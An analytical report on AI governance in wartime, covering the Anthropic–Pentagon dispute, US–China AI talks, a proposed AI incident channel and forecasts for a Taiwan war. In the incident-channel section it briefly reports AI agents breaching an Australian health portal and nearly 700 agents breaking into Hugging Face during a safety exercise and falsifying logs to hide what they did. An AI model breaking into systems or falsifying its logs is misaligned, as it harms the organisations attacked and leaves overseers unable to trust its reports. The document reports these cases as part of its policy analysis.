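Russia and Ukraine have both used AI-assisted drones for surveillance, targeting and attack, according to Project Ploughshares' *The Machines Aren’t Waiting*. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) generalizes from the growth of drone warfare, arguing that competition for survival overwhelms attempts at governance. It also compares AI with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons in eight respects and concludes that AI will be harder to control than they were.

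| Feature | Chemical and biological weapons | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic value | Military, limited | Military, high | Military and economic, extreme |
| Separating civilian from military use | Partly possible | Partly possible | Impossible |
| Verification | Visible facilities | Detectable materials | Software that outsiders cannot observe |
| Effect on reputation | Taboo | Stigma | Prestige |
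| Barriers to entry | Moderate | Very high | Low |
| Substitutes | Conventional weapons | Conventional weapons | None |
| Time to agree on rules | Decades | Decades | Years |
| Economic and military motives | Military only | Military only | Both at once |

AI does worst on every line, but this pattern is less significant than it looks because several lines measure nearly the same thing. The entries on strategic value, civilian use and motives all rest on the fact that AI is useful to both businesses and armies.

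Some of the entries are also doubtful. Dasdan puts the cost of developing a frontier model at hundreds of millions of dollars, which is low only compared with a nuclear programme. Outsiders can find large data centres and count many of the chips, though they cannot tell a model's purpose from satellite images. Dasdan accepts that tracking chips could help but expects better algorithms to make it less useful. That is a reason to expect verification to get harder, but it does not make verification impossible now. The comparison also treats the control of biological weapons as a success, although Dasdan later calls the treaty that bans them largely ineffective.

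Within two years, both sides in the Ukraine war went from using dozens of drones a month to thousands, and Ukraine was expected to make 4.5 million in 2025. Dasdan takes this growth as proof that years of talks about weapons had failed. But most of the drones were remotely piloted, while the Geneva talks concerned autonomous ones. No treaty limited how many drones Russia or Ukraine could build, so the growth shows that armies will build huge numbers of a cheap and useful weapon when no rule stops them, but not whether a rule would have stopped them.

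A proper test of how war affects shared rules needs a limit that already applied to both sides. Russia and Ukraine, for example, both belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention. In 2024 the United States accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent, against Ukrainian troops, and the organisation that enforces the convention found riot-control gas in samples that Ukraine had collected at the front. Russia denies breaking the treaty. If the accusations are true, Russia has broken the ban, but neither army has made gas one of its main weapons. This mixed record is better evidence of how a shared rule fares in war than the number of drones is.

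The extent of autonomous warfare is disputed. Campaigners told ABC News that drones able to strike on their own had appeared in a few places but not on a large scale. Swissinfo reported that in the autumn of 2026 the UN and the Red Cross could not confirm that any army had ever used one. RBC-Ukraine reports that operators increasingly assign tasks to groups of drones instead of flying each one, and that manufacturers expect people to keep deciding whether to strike.

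Dasdan calls the paper preliminary and its evidence suggestive, asks for systematic testing, and names results that would disprove the theory, such as a verified year-long pause in AI development that includes the main developers. That is a fair standard, and no such result has occurred. The theory may be right about AI, but the drone war does not establish it.

The war supports a narrower worry, that the rules may come too late. Drones went from a minor weapon to a central one in about two years, which is as long as the Geneva experts now have to write their instrument. By 2028 several armies may have organized their training, doctrine and factories around weapons that the instrument would restrict. The Pentagon created an Autonomous Warfare Command in October 2026, according to Stanciuc. Legro's study of the Second World War suggests that such habits are hard to reverse, because restraint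 lasted where it matched how armed forces already planned to fight.

### Anthropic's two exceptions

American law does not forbid fully autonomous weapons. A Pentagon directive requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force and senior approval for some systems, but the Pentagon can rewrite the directive. In early 2026, the company that made one frontier model therefore set the firmest limits on how the American military could use it.

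Anthropic's Claude was the first frontier model on the Pentagon's classified networks. The company allowed a wide range of military work, including intelligence analysis and operational planning, but barred the Pentagon from using Claude to conduct mass surveillance of Americans or power fully autonomous weapons. In January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that AI contracts permit any lawful use, which would have removed both restrictions.

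Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the company's limits on the use of its models for autonomous weapons and surveillance in a public statement on 26 February. He argued that current models were too unreliable to select and attack targets without a person, and would endanger American soldiers as well as civilians. He accepted that such weapons might one day be necessary for defence and offered to help make them more reliable. On surveillance, he argued that a promise to obey the law would not prevent abuse, because the government can lawfully buy records of people's movements and web browsing without a warrant, and AI could assemble them into a detailed picture of almost anyone's life.

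The Pentagon replied that it did not intend to do either, but that a private company should not decide how the military used tools it bought, because elected leaders and the officers under them, not suppliers, answer for military decisions. The Pentagon also worried that if a contract contained a disputed phrase such as "fully autonomous", a commander might have to ask a company for permission during an attack, or discover that a model refused to work.

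Both the Pentagon and the company had a reasonable case. Democratic governments normally decide how to use their weapons, and a company could impose bad limits as easily as good ones. But suppliers in other industries also refuse to sell products for uses they consider unsafe, and the Pentagon was free to buy from someone else. The harder question was whether it could punish a company for refusing.

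### From the breakdown to the strikes on Iran

Hegseth gave Anthropic until the evening of 27 February to accept the new terms. He threatened to label the company a supply-chain risk, a designation meant for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage, or to compel it to cooperate under the Korean War-era Defense Production Act. Amodei pointed out that the two threats contradicted each other, since one treated Claude as dangerous and the other as essential.

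Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products but gave the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation the same day. The next day the United States and Israel attacked Iran. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day, according to Antena 3. The Wall Street Journal reported that the US command for the Middle East had used Claude in the operation to assess intelligence, identify targets and simulate battles.

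The reported use did not clearly fall under either of Anthropic's exceptions. Claude was helping people choose targets, which the company allowed, and no public evidence shows that it ordered a strike by itself. But a rule against fully autonomous weapons does not ensure that officers have time to examine each suggestion, and with 1,000 targets in a day, some may have had very little.

Within hours of the breakdown, OpenAI announced that it had agreed to put its models on the classified networks. Its contract allowed all lawful purposes, but OpenAI said it also ruled out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The weapons clause barred the models from independently directing such weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy required human control. OpenAI argued that the contract fixed those rules as they stood when it signed, and that it would keep its own engineers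 and safety systems involved. Critics replied that existing policy did not ban autonomous weapons. After complaints, OpenAI added more explicit language on surveilling Americans, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted that the deal had looked "opportunistic and sloppy".

### Conflicting rulings

Anthropic challenged the designation in two courts, because the government had relied on two different laws.

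| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | Federal district court, California | Temporarily blocks the government's measures as probable retaliation for Anthropic's speech |
| 8 April | Federal appeals court, Washington | Refuses to suspend the designation under the other law |
| August | Federal district court, California | Finds the designation before it to be unconstitutional retaliation |
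| 25 September | Federal appeals court, Washington | Upholds the other designation by two votes to one |

The Washington judges took the war into account. In April they weighed the financial harm to one company against the risk of a court managing how the military obtained AI during an active conflict, and left the designation in place. In September the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Anthropic had told the courts that it could not alter or switch off a model the military was already running on its own classified systems. In October it asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The September ruling still stood in mid-November, so one designation was unconstitutional while the other remained in force.

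### Private limits in a larger war

This dispute began before the war with Iran. Hegseth had ordered the new contract terms seven weeks before the strikes, and the two sides had been arguing for some time. The war later gave the government a stronger argument in court and showed how much the military depended on the model it had just banned.

That dependence gave Anthropic some bargaining power, but Anthropic could not easily use it. A company can refuse to sign a new contract without harming anyone in the field. If it withdrew a model during a battle, it could get its own country's soldiers killed, and few companies would take that responsibility. Yet a company that can never withdraw its model cannot enforce its limits on how the model is used once the fighting starts. The appeals court's reasoning adds to the problem, because the more control a company keeps over its model, the more easily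 the government can call the company a risk.

Competition further weakens the limits that companies set on military use of their AI. The Pentagon found another supplier in a day, and an army can run models with downloadable weights without involving a supplier who could object. A limit that every leading American company adopted would be harder to get around, but a president might still be able to override it under the Defense Production Act. A court would be even less likely to block that during a war with China than during one with Iran.

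Limits set by private companies are also not reciprocal. Anthropic's exceptions restricted only the American military, and China had promised nothing in return. Chinese companies have little freedom to refuse their own government, since Chinese law obliges them to assist its intelligence work. In a war between the two countries, American officials could say that a company's limits were restraining only their side, and they would be right unless the Chinese military had accepted a similar limit.

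## US–China talks broken off and resumed, 2022–2026

Any agreed limit on both the American and Chinese militaries depends on the two governments talking. Since 2022, one or the other has broken off talks during three disputes, none of which led to fighting.

### Pelosi's visit to Taiwan

Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan on 2–3 August 2022. China claims the island as its territory and had warned against the trip. On 5 August its foreign ministry announced eight countermeasures. It cancelled talks between regional military commanders, defence policy talks and meetings on safety at sea. It also suspended cooperation on climate change, drugs, cross-border crime, legal assistance and the return of illegal migrants.

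China cut the talks meant to prevent collisions at sea while its forces were firing missiles into the waters around Taiwan. Senior Chinese officers also reportedly left calls from the Pentagon unanswered that week. But China did not cut talks on trade or finance, and Joe Biden and Xi Jinping still met in Bali in November, where they agreed to resume the climate talks.

The military talks took much longer to return. At a summit in California in November 2023, Biden and Xi agreed to restore them, and officials restarted them one at a time over the next ten months. After the same summit, China resumed the cooperation against illegal drugs that it had cut off, and in return Washington lifted trade restrictions on a Chinese police laboratory.

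### The balloon and the arms sales

In early 2023 the United States cut off contact first. A Chinese balloon had drifted across North America. The United States called it a spy balloon, while China said it was a civilian airship blown off course. On 3 February Secretary of State Antony Blinken postponed a visit to Beijing, saying the balloon had violated American sovereignty. An American fighter shot the balloon down the next day. Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who refused. China's defence ministry later said that shooting down the balloon had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation.

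Blinken made the trip in June 2023, but the defence ministers did not speak until April 2024. The balloon was one reason for the delay. Another was that in March 2023 China had appointed a defence minister, Li Shangfu, who was under American sanctions for buying Russian weapons, and it refused a formal meeting while the sanctions remained. Li lost the post that October.

China's next suspension was narrower. On 17 July 2024 it halted discussions on a second round of arms control talks because of American arms sales to Taiwan. The first round, in November 2023, had led to little, so China was giving up very little. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reports that a senior American official had expressed frustration publicly with China's responses. China left the military channels open, and regional commanders spoke that September for the first time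 since Pelosi's visit.

| Trigger | Channel | Who cut it, and the stated reason | Return | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pelosi's visit, August 2022 | Climate talks | China: the visit ignored its objections | November 2022 | 3 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Cooperation on drugs | China: same reason | Agreed November 2023 | 15 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Defence policy talks | China: same reason | January 2024 | 17 months |
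| Pelosi's visit | Talks on safety at sea | China: same reason | April 2024 | 20 months |
| Pelosi's visit | Talks between regional commanders | China: same reason | September 2024 | 25 months |
| Balloon, February 2023 | Blinken's visit to Beijing | United States: the balloon violated its sovereignty | June 2023 | 4 months |
| Balloon | Calls between defence ministers | China: the shooting-down spoiled the atmosphere | April 2024 | 14 months |
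| Arms sales to Taiwan, July 2024 | Arms control talks | China: the sales damaged the conditions for talks | No regular talks known by December 2026 | Over 28 months |

Military and nuclear channels failed early and took longest to return. Contact between the leaders recovered fastest, and trade officials kept talking throughout.

The US–China dialogue on AI is now part of the trade consultations, so in a dispute over Taiwan it might last longer than if the two defence ministries ran it. The planned memorandum on military crisis communication looks more likely to be cancelled, since it resembles the talks that China cancelled in 2022.

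### A dialogue that lapsed

The first official US–China talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. American officials from the White House and State Department met a Chinese delegation led by the foreign ministry. They discussed AI's risks and governance, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026), an essay collection from Tsinghua University in Beijing. The two sides issued no joint statement, and no second round is known to have followed for more than two years.

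Neither government announced that it was suspending the AI dialogue. Biden left office, Donald Trump's administration had other priorities, and nobody arranged another meeting. The dialogue lapsed through neglect and stayed closed for longer than any of the military channels cut off over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

Biden and Xi still reached their understanding on nuclear weapons during this gap, on 16 November 2024. According to the White House statement quoted by Asia Financial, they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", and an official Chinese summary included the same point. The leaders also called for prudence in developing military AI. They reached this agreement although China had suspended talks on the closely related subject of arms control only four months earlier.

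In *How will AI influence US-China relations in the next 5 years?*, published by the Brookings Institution, an American research organisation, R. David Edelman credits unofficial talks. Edelman says that around 2020, serious defence officials in each country suspected the other of putting AI in or near control of its nuclear weapons. Researchers and former officials kept discussing the problem under administrations of both American parties, and diplomats later turned the result into a statement. Edelman calls formal engagement at the time "non-existent", which overstates the case, because officials had met in Geneva that May. The unofficial talks did last, however, with Xiao and colleagues counting 14 rounds between Tsinghua and Brookings since October 2019, a period that includes all three disputes.

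The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, though Patricia Kim, in the same Brookings collection, describes it as a pledge to exclude AI from nuclear command and control systems. An army could still let AI analyse radar warnings and advise a president who has ten minutes to decide. Sun Chenghao, one of the Tsinghua researchers, thinks a complete ban on AI in command and control systems is unrealistic, and suggests breaking them down into steps, identifying the risk at each, and agreeing which steps must stay with people.

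### The dialogue returns in 2026

| Date | Event | What the governments put in writing |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024, Geneva | First official talks on AI | No joint statement |
| November 2024, Lima | Biden and Xi on human control of nuclear use | A White House statement and a matching Chinese summary |
| October 2025, Busan | Trump and Xi meet; both sides favour cooperation on AI | General statements only |
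| May 2026, Beijing | Trump and Xi agree to launch an official dialogue | Confirmed by China's foreign ministry |
| 20 September 2026, New York | First AI talks within the trade consultations | A brief Chinese announcement |
| 23–25 September 2026, Washington | Agreement to create an incident channel | Separate statements the next day |
| 19 November 2026, Shenzhen | Reported understanding on humans in military decisions | Nothing on military AI |

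After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a "protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors such as criminal groups, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. By September, according to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, the agenda also included AI agents that escape their operators' control. Both governments can discuss these dangers without admitting that they might go to war with each other.

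Xinhua's *China, U.S. have candid, in-depth, constructive exchanges during consultations* (2026), a report on trade, mentions the September talks in one sentence at the end. The summit produced slightly more, and Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) lists a dialogue on risks and benefits, another round in November, and a channel for AI-related incidents. According to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), the White House said that what it called the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November. The two accounts agree on the main points, but neither gives a date for opening the channel.

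Bessent set out more detailed aims on 10 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He also warned against illusions about their differences.

Nine days later Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen. The understanding on military AI that Bessent reported afterwards is looser than the nuclear one. Reuters reported one version, carried by The Straits Times, in which "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". A general who approved an invasion plan would satisfy that wording even if software then chose every target. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) summarizes Xi's remarks without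 mentioning military AI. The next day Trump announced that he and Xi would also create "joint guardrails" on AI, but he gave no details or timetable, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

### Did the November round take place?

Probably nobody outside the two governments knows whether the talks planned for 27 November took place. UDN reported that officials had held several meetings, online and in person, to settle the agenda and the participants. But it published the date in advance, and neither government appears to have confirmed the talks since. The leaders discussed AI in Shenzhen, though their conversation was not a session of the official dialogue.

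A missed date would not prove that the dialogue had failed. According to UDN, the two sides originally agreed only to meet before the end of the year, and Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Florida in December. Still, if outsiders cannot confirm that its meetings take place, the dialogue could lapse unnoticed, as the Geneva talks did.

### How an incident channel would work

Suppose an AI agent run by an American company breaks into a Chinese hospital's computers and shuts them down. The company would first have to notice and tell Washington. If officials judged the event serious enough to report, a duty officer would tell Beijing which system was involved, what it had accessed and whether anyone had stopped it. Chinese technicians would check this against their own records before advising their leaders whether to treat the event as an accident.

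Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that each government would first need domestic rules requiring AI companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then need to agree on a threshold for telling each other. He also expects the channel to need its own technical staff. In mid-November, public statements still did not explain what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

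Analysts differ somewhat on what should trigger a notice. Triolo would start with any agent that gains unauthorised access to websites or other online systems in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, as in the hospital example. A low threshold could overload the duty officers with minor cases, while a high one might delay the warning until the damage was done. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents from deliberate attacks and thinks anything affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly.

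Two cases in 2026 showed that a government's information about AI incidents might be late or unreliable. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian government health portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, Information Age reported. Nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models also broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and falsified logs to hide what they had done, according to VOA's summary of a Reuters report. A government that relied on such logs could unknowingly give its rival a false account.

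Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that its survival would depend on how well it protects sensitive information. This is harder than it was for missile launch notices, which reveal very little. A useful AI notice might reveal how an agent got into a network, and the receiving government could use the same route for an attack. That government might also suspect that the notice was a lie to cover a deliberate operation. The channel would therefore work best if technicians had already exchanged notices about minor incidents and found them accurate.

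### The Moscow–Washington hotline

After important messages took hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in June 1963 to set up a hotline, which opened that August. It originally used a pair of teleprinter links instead of a telephone because written messages reduced translation mistakes and gave leaders time to think. Operators on both sides staffed it day and night and sent test messages every hour.

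The hotline between Washington and Moscow had its first serious use in the Arab–Israeli war of June 1967. On 8 June Israeli forces attacked an American intelligence ship, the *Liberty*, in what Israel called a case of mistaken identity. American aircraft took off from carriers in the Mediterranean, and Soviet commanders could have mistaken them for an attack on Egypt, a Soviet partner. President Lyndon Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow that the aircraft were going to investigate. An AI incident channel would similarly let one side explain an alarming event before the other responds to it.

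The two governments also used the hotline during later wars and after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979. Neither closed it in protest. Doing so would have had little effect, since the line involved no visits or public meetings to cancel, and both sides feared an accidental nuclear war. In 2013 the United States and Russia agreed to send warnings about cyber incidents through the centres that already handled their missile notices. The AI channel could copy this arrangement, with permanent staff and routine messages sent regardless of the state of relations.

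The United States and China have had a hotline between their leaders since 1998 and one between their defence ministries since 2008, but a hotline is only useful if someone answers it. When an American spy plane and a Chinese fighter collided near Hainan in April 2001, American diplomats struggled for hours to reach anyone in authority. A common explanation is that Chinese officers cannot speak for their government until the party leadership has decided what to say. Regular testing would not solve this, because a duty officer could acknowledge every test message and still have no permission to give a substantive reply. The two governments would need to agree in advance which facts technicians may exchange without asking their leaders.

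### Does Beijing want these channels?

China has often suspended dialogue to punish the United States, as it did with military exchanges in 2008 and 2010 over arms sales to Taiwan. American ships and aircraft operate near China's coast far more often than Chinese forces approach America's. Many in Beijing think reliable crisis channels would encourage the Americans to take more risks there, which gives Chinese officers a reason beyond anger to suspend contact. If that view prevailed in a dispute over Taiwan, China could cut off an AI channel run by the military just when both sides needed it.

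The talks have repeatedly resumed, which suggests that both governments value them. All three military channels that China cancelled in 2022 came back, and the AI dialogue resumed under a different American president. In November 2026, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. China protested and threatened countermeasures, but Xi still met Trump and called for more communication on AI. A few days later Beijing extended its pause on restricting mineral exports to the United States, according to The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga*.

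That restraint may be temporary. According to the same report, Xi wants stable relations before a party leadership congress in 2027, and Zhou Mi, a researcher at China's Commerce Ministry, said that action was still possible. Beijing is also less sensitive about chip rules than about Taiwan, which led to two of the three disputes.

Wang Zichen, of the Center for China and Globalization in Beijing, sees the recent emphasis on military dialogue and regular contact between officials as an attempt to make stability more durable, ABC News reported. The record since 2022 gives some reason to doubt that this will work, because China cut contact between officials while the two leaders kept meeting. That record fits both views of Beijing's motives if China wants dialogue in the long run but is willing to go without it for months. Wanting dialogue in the long run would help little in a crisis, which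 may be over in weeks, since even the climate talks, which resumed first, were suspended for three months.

These disputes don't show what either government would do once its forces were under fire. The only weapon either country fired at the other's property in them was the American missile that brought down an uncrewed balloon. China took little risk in refusing a call from the Pentagon in February 2023, because nobody expected war that week. Silence would be far more dangerous in a real emergency, so Beijing might answer. The danger of accidental clashes led the American and Russian militaries to open a new line days after Russia invaded Ukraine. But in an emergency Chinese commanders would also have more to hide, and less reason to believe what the Americans told them.

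## Forecasts and models of AI governance in a US–China war

Few analysts have tried to predict what a war between the United States and China would do to AI agreements. The most direct attempt is *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which also produced the compute-cap proposal. The paper describes 15 developments that could cause governments to lose the ability to restrain AI, and war between the two countries falls under one of them, "geopolitical changes".

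Barnett argues that as long as the United States and China continue to dominate both AI and world politics, they could agree on limits on AI and each bring in its allies. He expects a war to end even basic diplomacy between them, and with it any talks on verification. Even if both leaders came to fear during the war that AI threatened human survival, they would have to rebuild diplomatic channels while still fighting. Each side would also face more pressure to build stronger AI, because it might bring victory.

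Barnett cites no historical case for this, and the one war the two countries have fought, in Korea, is partly evidence against it. American and Chinese officers began armistice talks in July 1951 and negotiated on and off for two years while their armies kept fighting. The Korean case supports Barnett more on verification than on diplomacy. The armistice provided for teams from neutral countries to check that neither side brought in new weapons, but each side accused the other of cheating, and the teams stopped inspecting in 1956.

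### What a war could make permanent

Barnett also judges how hard it would be to reverse each of the 15 developments.

| How hard to reverse | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better algorithms; new kinds of AI that need far less computing power; training a catastrophically dangerous model; releasing one; releasing AI that can survive without people |
| Difficult | Geopolitical changes; losing track of existing chips; losing track of new chips; training spread over many small sites; failed limits on research; society's dependence on AI |
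| Reversible | Tampering with chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states refusing verification; weak enforcement |

The rating for geopolitical changes covers more than war, since the category also includes the spread of AI development to more countries and a world in which fewer states side with either power. Refusing verification does not seem to belong among the reversible developments, because American and Russian inspectors have not inspected each other's nuclear bases since 2020.

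Barnett thinks geopolitical change could also directly cause a country to train a catastrophically dangerous model, meaning one that could do enormous harm or greatly help someone build a model that would. Governments could not undo this after a ceasefire, because the largest openly available models take up only about a terabyte and no known method can prove to a rival that every copy of one is gone. Inspectors would then have to watch every group of chips able to run the model. A few chips are enough to run a frontier model, while training one may take 10,000 to 100,000.

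On this argument, the lasting damage would depend more on what the two governments trained during the break in talks than on how long the break lasted. A six-week war in which one side built such a model might do more harm than a six-month war in which neither did.

### The loss of Taiwan's chip plants

A war over Taiwan would also threaten the supply of AI chips. *Taiwan's Silicon Shield Is Turning Into a Target* (Powers-Riggs and Bresnick, 2025) reports that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes nearly all of the most powerful ones. By 2025, TSMC had begun making advanced chips in Arizona but still had to send them to Taiwan for packaging, the step that turns a piece of silicon into a working component. Powers-Riggs and Bresnick thought the United States was unlikely to gain real independence from Taiwan's chip industry before 2030.

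If bombing, sabotage or a blockade closed Taiwan's chip plants, AI companies could not easily expand their data centres, and AI progress would slow. American companies might suffer more than Chinese ones, because US export controls have already forced China to rely more on its own, weaker chips. In that case, the American lead would shrink. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two countries are especially likely to race when they are nearly level.

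Better algorithms would offset some of the delay. Barnett cites estimates that they cut the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the lowest rate, after two years with no new chips, existing chips could do work that would have taken nine times as many at the start.

Losing the plants would also make chips harder to trace. A compute cap is easiest to enforce while a few factories make all the advanced chips, because officials can track each chip from the factory. After a war, the United States and China would probably each rebuild production at home and treat it as a military secret. Chips already in use would become scarce, which would encourage smuggling and hoarding.

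However, the industry might not spread very far. Barnett points out that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, and that only a few suppliers make the specialised memory and the machines that print circuits. Barnett also considers new chips much easier to track than those already sold. Chips that governments hid during a war would therefore probably be a bigger problem afterwards than new ones.

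Slower AI progress helps governance mainly if somebody uses the extra time to work on it. Two years without new chips would help negotiators in peacetime, but two governments at war would probably use them to look for other ways to get ahead.

### AI as a reason to fight

Taiwan's chips could also help cause the war. Analysts used to think the chips protected the island because China needed them too. But export controls now keep the best ones out of China, and Powers-Riggs and Bresnick argue that Beijing might therefore attack partly to cut off the American supply. The incentive would be strongest before the United States could make enough chips at home.

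They do not think this would outweigh politics. Beijing's main reason for wanting Taiwan has nothing to do with AI. They also note China's weak economy, doubts about its army's readiness, and signs that its leaders may not expect artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at most mental tasks, as soon as Silicon Valley does. But Chinese leaders could change their minds if they came to believe the United States was about to take a permanent lead.

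*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), a set of proposals for a single American-led effort to build AGI, recommends that Washington prepare for a nuclear-armed rival to threaten strikes, including nuclear ones, if the rival thinks the project is close to giving the United States a decisive advantage. It also recommends planning for a pause in case the project's AI becomes too dangerous. The United States would tell China about the pause, ideally with evidence that China could verify, and start work on a treaty to stop the technology from spreading.

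In Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025), the developers of an AI strategy game report that players whose governments are falling behind sometimes use military force to stop the leader from deploying its most powerful AI.

If these accounts are right, an AI agreement could make war a little less likely by reassuring each side that the other was not about to pull far ahead in AI. If the agreement collapsed during a crisis, both governments would lose that reassurance when they most needed it.

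### Data centres and secret programmes

Data centres would be tempting targets in a war. Most of the world's AI computing power sits in relatively few large ones, as Barnett notes, so a few successful attacks could prevent a country from training new frontier models. The attacks would not stop the country from using its existing models, which run on far fewer chips.

A country under attack would have good reason to spread its remaining chips over smaller, hidden sites. Researchers are already learning to train one model across several distant sites, and a war would make this work militarily urgent. The methods would still exist after a ceasefire, so inspectors who had expected to watch a few enormous buildings, each with its own power supply, might instead have to find small clusters in basements and army bases.

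Governments would probably also control their AI companies more closely and classify more of their research. Outsiders would then lose much of the evidence they use to follow AI progress, such as published papers and product launches. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped printing work on nuclear fission, guessed that the Americans were building a bomb, and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme. If AI laboratories stopped publishing during a war, an enemy could likewise fear a breakthrough, whether or not the laboratories had made one.

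Wartime secrecy would also weaken limits on AI research. Barnett thinks a government might struggle to run a hidden AI programme in peacetime, because few people can do the work and others would notice if they disappeared. In a war, scientists often disappear into secret work, so their absence would be weak evidence of a hidden AI programme.

### The end of contact between researchers

*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui et al., 2025) reports that American and Chinese researchers work together more than those of any other two countries. In AI safety, China overtook Britain in 2017 as the main source of foreign co-authors for American researchers. But most American AI safety papers have no foreign co-author, so the field would not lose much of its research in a war.

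The larger loss would be personal contact. Unofficial meetings between American and Chinese experts helped prepare the 2024 understanding on nuclear weapons, and people who know each other's work can judge whether a technical claim is honest. Governments would also distrust researchers with ties to the enemy. In 1950, shortly before American and Chinese troops fought in Korea, US officials accused the rocket scientist Qian Xuesen of being a communist and took away his security clearance. He left for China in 1955 and led its missile development.

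Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals could cooperate fairly safely on ways to verify AI agreements. The Cold War offers some precedent. In the early 1960s the United States gave the Soviet Union the basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorized use of nuclear weapons, and the two countries later ran joint experiments on verifying nuclear tests. They were not at war with each other in either case, and a US–China war would probably halt such projects. But if researchers had already published a method that both sides trusted, negotiators could return to it after a ceasefire.

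### How scientific bodies have treated enemies

Scientists have sometimes excluded former enemies from international science for longer than the war lasted. In October 1914, 93 prominent Germans, including Fritz Haber and the physicist Max Planck, signed a manifesto denying that German troops had committed atrocities in Belgium. Scientists from the Allied countries remembered the manifesto, and in 1919 their academies founded the International Research Council, which excluded Germany and its wartime allies. The council lifted the ban in 1926, but the German academies felt insulted and declined to join. Mathematicians kept Germans out of their international congresses in 1920 and 1924 and readmitted them in 1928.

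German scientists continued their research after World War I and kept some contact with foreigners. In the mid-1920s, young German physicists developed much of quantum mechanics, partly through visits to Niels Bohr's institute in Copenhagen. Denmark had been neutral in the war, and a neutral country might likewise give American and Chinese AI researchers somewhere to meet after a US–China war.

CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, dealt with Russia more gradually. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, CERN's member states decided not to renew its cooperation agreements with Russia and Belarus. The Russian agreement ran until 30 November 2024, when several hundred scientists at Russian institutes had to stop taking part in CERN's work. CERN still welcomed Russians employed elsewhere, and it kept an agreement with an international research centre in Dubna, near Moscow. Ukraine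 was only an associate member and none of the full members was fighting Russia directly, so the laboratory could wait for the agreement to expire.

American and Russian crews kept living together on the International Space Station during the same war, and in July 2022 their space agencies agreed to launch each other's astronauts. Russian engines keep the station in orbit and American solar panels supply much of its power, so neither country could easily run it alone. Bucknall and colleagues cite the station as an example of rivals pooling their strengths.

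The station is a poor guide to relations with China, which has never taken part in it. Since 2011 the US Congress has barred NASA from working directly with China without special permission, and China has built its own station.

### The UN panel and the AI safety institutes

The UN's scientific panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals, not as government representatives. It could therefore keep meeting during a US–China war even if both governments ignored it. The General Assembly appoints the members, and most of its member countries would probably stay neutral, so a ban on one side's scientists, like the one on German scientists after 1918, is unlikely.

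Wartime secrecy, though, would hide the most important evidence from the panel. The panel also has no equivalent of the station's engines and solar panels, so either power could leave without losing anything it needed. The United States opposed the panel's membership even in peacetime.

The network of national AI safety institutes is closer to the International Research Council. Nine countries and the European Union launched the network in November 2024 to develop shared methods for testing AI models. Its members include the United States and several of its allies, but not China. A war could therefore bring the members closer together, with the institutes testing models for allied armies and sharing findings on Chinese models. Members such as Kenya and Singapore might not want to take part. China could set up a similar group with its own partners, which would split AI testing into blocs without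 any country formally leaving an organization.

### How likely is a war over Taiwan?

Published forecasts vary widely, partly because they cover different events and periods.

| Source | Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| casens | September 2025 | Invasion by 2028 | 15% |
| casens | November 2025 | Invasion by 2028 | 10% |
| casens | November 2025 | Full blockade by 2030 | 40% |
| casens | November 2025 | Full blockade by 2035 | 70% |
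| TradingPedia | June 2026 | Invasion by the end of 2027 | 15.5% |

The first four figures come from public forecasts on the website Metaculus. *Will China launch a full-scale invasion of Taiwan by the following years?* (casens, 2022) is the main question, and 886 people had answered it by November 2025. Only 90 had answered the question about a blockade. The forecast chance of an invasion by 2028 fell by a third in about two months, which suggests that a difference of five points means little.

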